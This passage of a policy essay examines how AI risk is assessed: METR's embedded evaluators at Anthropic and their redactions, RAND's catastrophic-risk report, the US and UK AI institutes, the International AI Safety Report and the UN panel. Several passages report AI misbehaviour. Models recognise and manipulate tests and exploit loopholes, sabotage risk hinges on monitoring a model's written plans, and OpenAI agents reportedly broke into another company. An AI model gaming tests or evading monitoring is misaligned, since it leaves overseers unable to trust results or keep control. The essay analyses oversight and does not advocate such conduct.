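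| Six METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | About as much as Anthropic's own risk staff | Make limited redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, announced November 2026 | What each agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic did not use its veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions.

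Anthropic used its power to redact the November assessment heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic cut most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The full text ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi's commentary on the published version, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

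McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it and so increase the danger. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Safety and commercial motives would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. Readers are still better placed than those who had only the three-in-a-million figure Pearl Buck reported, because they know that a fuller argument exists and who has read it.

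CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal tools. They can publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic compared them with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but unlike a bank, it can remove them.

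OpenAI's assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which also publish independently. Using four organisations protects OpenAI's arrangement if any one of them fails. But METR now serves both companies, so if it ran out of money or lost its reputation, both would lose an assessor at once. METR's *Featured Research* explains that donations fund METR and that it takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

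If a company withdrew access, the assessors would keep what they had published and what they remembered, but they could no longer update their findings, and confidentiality would prevent them from sharing much of what they remembered. No American law requires a company to let them back in. California requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify material changes, but not to admit resident assessors. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review if a risk report covers models past the research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The company says it has passed that threshold, so the rule could now apply. Anthropic's board could change the rule after consulting the trust that elects most of the directors.

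Anthropic has signalled that it intends to keep its embedded evaluators. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the October prospectus to mean that the company will keep them whatever other companies do, but that the whole industry must agree on a slowdown.

Assessors leave too. At a turnover rate of 20% a year, the chance that all six METR staff are still there a year later is 26%. Longer placements would preserve more knowledge, but assessors might come to see the industry's problems as the industry does, a risk that Japan's nuclear regulator also ran. Anthropic's policy is meant to limit this risk in formal reviews by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

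### Whether an old assessment is worth keeping

An engineer at an AI company might object that none of this is worth preserving, because a test result describes one model, which will be obsolete in six months. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that the International AI Safety Report, which the next section covers, needed an early update for this reason. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed so often. An old finding that a model could not do something dangerous may even be harmful if people keep repeating it about a successor that can.

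The objection holds for most individual results, but not for the threshold for AI-accelerated research, which Anthropic first wrote when its models could do little research on their own and was still arguing over in November 2026. That argument depended on old results. METR could not have said that progress had doubled, and nobody could have calculated the 1.9, if Anthropic had discarded earlier models' scores as obsolete or if those scores could not be put on the same scale as the new ones.

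Staff can also reuse earlier reasoning if its scope is explicit. In 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the company's claim that the assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A hypothetical argument of this kind could depend on two conditions: a model cannot plan a long deception without writing the plan down, and staff monitor what it writes. Testers can start with those conditions when a new model arrives. If the model can plan a long deception without writing it down, they know that the first condition has failed and that monitoring no longer provides much protection.

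This works only while the company can trust the tests. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly detect and manipulate testing. If they do, a reassuring result could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Anthropic also expects that AI may come to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. A new employee trying to learn why the company once judged a model safe might then find complete, clearly written reasoning but still have to ask whether the AI that wrote it had an interest in the conclusion.

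Companies also have to reassess risk more often when the pace of change increases. If the pace doubles, six months bring as much change as a year used to. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and sooner for a model significantly more capable or risky than those it has already analysed.

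## Public bodies that assess AI risk

A US law requires the government to assess catastrophic risks, including those from AI, but it requires a report only every ten years. Anthropic publishes its own reports far more often. Governments have also set up AI assessments without passing a law, either on their own or by agreement with other governments. These arrangements differ in who can stop the work and how easily.

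| Assessment | Authority | When it repeats | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American report on global catastrophic risk | Act of Congress, 2022 | Every ten years, next in December 2033 | Congress |
| British AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision, 2023 | No schedule in law | Ministers |
| American Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Administration's decision, 2023 | No schedule in law | The administration |
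| International AI Safety Report | Summit of governments, 2023 | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Its backers, above all Britain |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Regular assessments | The General Assembly |

### A law that names no technology

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced by two Republican and two Democratic senators that June, would have required the president to form a committee of senior officials within 90 days and send Congress a single assessment within a year. The version that Congress passed that December assigned the assessment to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and required a new one every ten years.

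Stark found that offices close to the head of government lose institutional memory soonest, so moving the work away from the White House and making it a recurring task probably helped preserve that memory. But Congress also dropped a requirement that the main report be unclassified, so the department has no duty under the Act to publish it.

The law is now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security. Each report must include expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, separating likelihood from consequences. It must also give these estimates for the most worrying individual threats "where reasonably feasible and credible", and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. Finally, it must explain what limits the assessment and propose how the government could keep assessing these risks between reports.

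The law's examples of threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", but it does not mention AI. The term "emerging technologies" lets each team choose the technologies that matter at the time, whereas the asteroid survey law set a fixed size of 140 metres for the objects it covers.

### RAND's assessment

The department and FEMA passed the work to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit policy institute, runs for the government. The centre's 19 contributors interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024). They searched research databases for set keywords and reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards. They assessed how each hazard could cause a catastrophe, how it would affect human life, ecosystems, society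 and people's capabilities, and how good the evidence was.

The report was due by 23 December 2023. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced it on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It is unclear when the department sent its own report to Congress.

Willis and colleagues explained at length why they did not focus on probabilities. They thought the evidence on some hazards was too thin, and they feared that a single scale would hide the differences between hazards such as volcanoes and wars. They gave figures where they trusted the science, such as one supervolcanic eruption about every 15,000 years. They reported that published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

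Their list of tasks omits the combined 30-year estimate, which the law lists first and does not qualify with "where feasible". They concluded instead that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. Their caution is understandable, because people can keep using a figure with no calculation behind it after everyone who knew how weak it was is gone, as happened with "three in a million". But the next team will have no combined estimate to compare with its own. A wide range, with a warning about how little evidence supported it, would have given that team something to revise.

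### Thirty years without a takeover

Two of the contributors, Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop, covered AI, mainly as something that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. For example, it could help a malicious user design a pathogen, or make financial trades so quickly that people could not stop a crash. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, because it depends on human decisions and there is little evidence or rigorous modelling.

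The chapter is more definite about AI taking control from humanity. It finds "no compelling evidence" that this could happen in the next 30 years and calls such scenarios thought exercises. The footnote for the 30-year judgement cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in models' abilities are a mirage. Neither gives the judgement much support, because a system would not have to be conscious to take control and could acquire the necessary abilities gradually.

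The same chapter reports a study in which 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median estimate for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was also 5%. These estimates are opinions and cover more than a takeover, so they do not directly contradict the judgement. But a reader in 2033 who finds only the sentence about 30 years could easily take it to mean that a takeover before 2054 is impossible. The chapter does not name any development that would show the judgement is out of date.

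That reader will also struggle to tell which way the 2024 team thought AI risk was moving. The team listed it as increasing in a table in the final chapter, but wrote nearby that the uncertainties make any change difficult to determine with confidence. The reader may not be able to ask them, because at a turnover of 20% a year, there is a 75% chance that neither Kalra nor Lathrop will still be at RAND nine years after the report came out.

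Other researchers at RAND returned to the subject within 17 months. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts which measures would do most to prevent catastrophes, including loss of human control. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the same method with 272 experts from around the world.

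Willis and colleagues had expected structured surveys of this kind to be inadequate for very new risks. Nobody can yet check the experts' answers against events, so the later studies cannot settle whether that expectation was right. The studies do show that a team able to do more than search the literature could have collected the "expert estimates" Congress asked for.

### A deadline that may never start

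The assessment was meant to lead to preparations. The U.S. Code requires the department to add an annex to each of the government's joint disaster plans, containing a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe. Planners must assume that the catastrophe has disabled several kinds of infrastructure, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces can give little help. FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of adding the annex, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise.

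The law sets no deadline for writing the annex, and both later deadlines run from it, so an agency that never writes it misses no deadline. One of the plans in question is FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), whose first edition came out three months after the Act passed. It is unclear whether FEMA has since written the annex or held the exercise.

FEMA's own future has meanwhile been in dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026) recounts that in January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the agency and dismissed every member of its National Advisory Council, which Congress had created by law. Kristi Noem, who co-chaired the review while she was homeland security secretary, repeated the president's calls to eliminate FEMA in its existing form. Press reports described a proposal to cut half the staff. The final report,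 approved in May 2026, still recommended a smaller workforce. GAO, the congressional audit office, has asked FEMA to write a strategic plan and work out what staff it needs, and the Department of Homeland Security agreed.

FEMA's National Risk Index, which is separate from the report on global catastrophes, compares the danger from 18 natural hazards in every American county. Local officials use it to plan for floods and hurricanes. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) recommended that FEMA check how far the results depend on its choice of data and methods whenever it makes significant changes to them. The department declined, saying it has no further data updates planned. If FEMA is not planning to update this index, it seems unlikely to volunteer a new report on AI before 2033.

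The agencies FEMA works with also change. The law requires the secretary to coordinate with a long list of officials, including the administrator of the US Agency for International Development, which the administration dismantled in 2025.

### How long a finding lasts

One ten-year cycle covers hazards that change at very different speeds. Suppose a finding stays true for *m* years on average, with the same chance of going out of date at any moment, and a new report appears every *T* years. The share of the time for which the latest finding is still true is then

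(*m* ÷ *T*) × (1 − *e*⁻ᵀᐟᵐ)

| Average life of a finding | Report every ten years | Report every year | Report every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 91% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10 years | 63% | 95% | 98% |
| 2 years | 20% | 79% | 88% |

The frequency of supervolcanic eruptions belongs in the top row of the table or above it, and findings about what AI can do belong in the bottom row or below it. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of task tripled every year for ten years, it would grow about 59,000-fold, to roughly 15 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, but it shows how much readers would have to guess between assessments published ten years apart.

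The ten-year rule is still worth having as a minimum. Three presidential elections fall between the Act and its second report, and whoever is secretary in 2033 will have to return to the subject even if the government has lost interest. The secretary may report sooner, but the Act doesn't require an earlier report in response to events. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, the next required report was seven years away.

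More frequent reports cost more money, and a team that must produce the same document every few months is tempted to copy the last one, as in the example of the dam. Congress could reduce that temptation by keeping the full report on its ten-year schedule and requiring only the AI chapter more often, with an extra review whenever a developer declares that it has crossed a threshold of this kind.

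### Two institutes without a statute

Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced AI in November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Both governments acted without waiting for legislation. The British institute was part of the technology ministry and grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House adviser.

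The institutes could move quickly. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and by the end of that year the two institutes had jointly tested models from both companies. Such tests provide evidence that a literature review like RAND's cannot. But the companies had agreed voluntarily, and the institutes had no legal power to require access.

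Willis and colleagues had counted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a step towards managing the risk because it required developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than three months after RAND announced the report. Kelly left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign AI systems, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

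The British institute had already survived a change of government, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, gave it a new team on criminal misuse, to be run jointly with the interior ministry, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than the new name suggests. The institute kept studying how people might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

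Work on weapons and cyberattacks continued in both countries, probably because security officials want it whatever they think of AI safety as a cause. OpenAI's Preparedness team had similarly lasted because product teams needed its tests. Work on bias had no such backing in Britain. Other governments were also changing their emphasis. According to Lawfare, the G7 group of rich democracies had grown more concerned about safety, but then played it down in favour of messages about prosperity.

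Ministers can therefore redirect an institute with an announcement. This threatens any line of work that has fallen out of favour, but it also lets the institute adapt as the dangers change. If Congress or Parliament had to amend the list of dangers an institute tests for, the list would soon be out of date, much as the law behind the Pentagon's testing office may have fallen behind the way the armed services buy weapons.

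### Writing the International AI Safety Report

The British institute also helps produce the best-known public assessment of AI risk. Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work from the start. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

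More than 30 people, led by Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went for review to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, civil-society groups, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers used comments "where appropriate" and kept full discretion over the text, so no government or company could veto a finding. The second edition makes no policy recommendations.

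The International AI Safety Report is more independent in its content than in its organisation. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat sits in the AI Security Institute, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026). Of the 14 people Bengio and colleagues list in the secretariat, nine belong to the institute and five to Mila, a research institute in Quebec. A British minister who closed or redirected the AI Security Institute could therefore disrupt an assessment that 30 governments rely on. Losing a government's backing is less serious. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, backed the first edition but not the second, which was still published.

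Enough people stayed between editions to remember how the team had reached its conclusions. Bengio remained chair. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had led the writing of the first edition, advised on planning the second until July 2025 and then became consultants to the new team. About half of the first writing group returned. This is high turnover for one year, but the people who left did not all go at once. Each section of the new edition also records what has changed since the last and where evidence is missing.

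The 2025 edition had covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. After consulting widely, the team also narrowed the report's scope, dropping these topics to concentrate on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly to avoid duplicating the new UN panel's work. It explained the change in the report, so a later reader will not take the omission of privacy as a finding that the risk has gone. But the UN panel published nothing until five months later, and a topic handed from one body to another can be lost if the second has other priorities.

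### The same conclusion on weaker evidence

In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report described a broad consensus that existing AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control, and wide disagreement about the following years. The February 2026 edition again concluded that current systems lacked those abilities, and added that systems were improving in relevant areas such as working on their own.

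The conclusion had stayed almost the same, but one of its main supports had weakened. Much of the evidence that a system cannot do something comes from tests, and Bengio and colleagues also found that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers might therefore miss a dangerous ability before release. A minister who compared only the two conclusions would not have seen that the evidence had weakened.

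The assessment covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company in summer 2026. That incident does not meet the assessment's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control, but it is relevant to how well AI systems can act against their developers' wishes.

The team has issued updates between editions to shorten such gaps. The International AI Safety Report announced a second "key update" in November 2025, about ten weeks before the full edition. These updates let the team respond to events sooner, but nothing outside the team requires them.

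### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a more formal basis. In August 2025 the General Assembly approved its terms of reference and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their role is "scientific rather than regulatory", according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, and covers AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks.

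The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. According to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations, the report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI. The report has sections on the evidence in each field and on what remains unknown. Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the panel's task is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The United Nations promises regular assessments and shorter briefs on particular topics. If the panel delivers them, it should avoid the ten-year problem.

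The UN Secretary-General was less restrained about policy than the panel, which the UN sponsors. At the launch, he told governments "Do not wait" and said that they could no longer claim ignorance (United Nations, 2026). He was entitled to say this, since acting on the science is his job and not the panel's, but critics may now find it harder to see the panel as neutral. The UN panel on nuclear war may face the same problem.

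Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, and the United Nations also names him as co-chair of the panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. He brings experience that the panel would otherwise have had to acquire, and the two bodies can divide the work. But agreement between them is not independent confirmation, and both would need a new leader if he retired. The panel could also lose much of its accumulated knowledge if most of its 40 members leave when their three-year terms end in 2029. The General Assembly could prevent this by reappointing some of them.

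A formally permanent body can still be ignored. Ressa told UN News (2026) that the question is whether member states will act. They can also turn to other forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes how, within about six weeks, G7 leaders met AI executives in France, the UN met in Geneva, and China prepared a conference in Shanghai, where it is building its own international AI organisation.

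### Who gets to see the evidence

The most independent bodies have the least access to unreleased models. The International AI Safety Report, for example, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues could judge the importance of this, but they had no power to make the companies hand over the tests. They also observed that developers have an incentive to withhold important information.

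A government institute can examine AI systems more closely than a UN expert can, and METR's staff at Anthropic can examine them more closely still. Both need the company's permission and may have to keep part of what they learn confidential. An institute also answers to a minister, who may want good relations with the companies it tests. A UN expert has less reason to worry about these constraints, but learns of a dangerous ability only after somebody with access has found it and chosen to disclose it.

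Making the panels more independent would therefore not improve their reports much unless the people with access could pass on more of what they find. Congress could have helped by including a right to evidence in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, but the Act gives the secretary new authority only to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The department can ask RAND to read everything that AI companies have published about their models, but the Act does not require those companies to disclose anything more.
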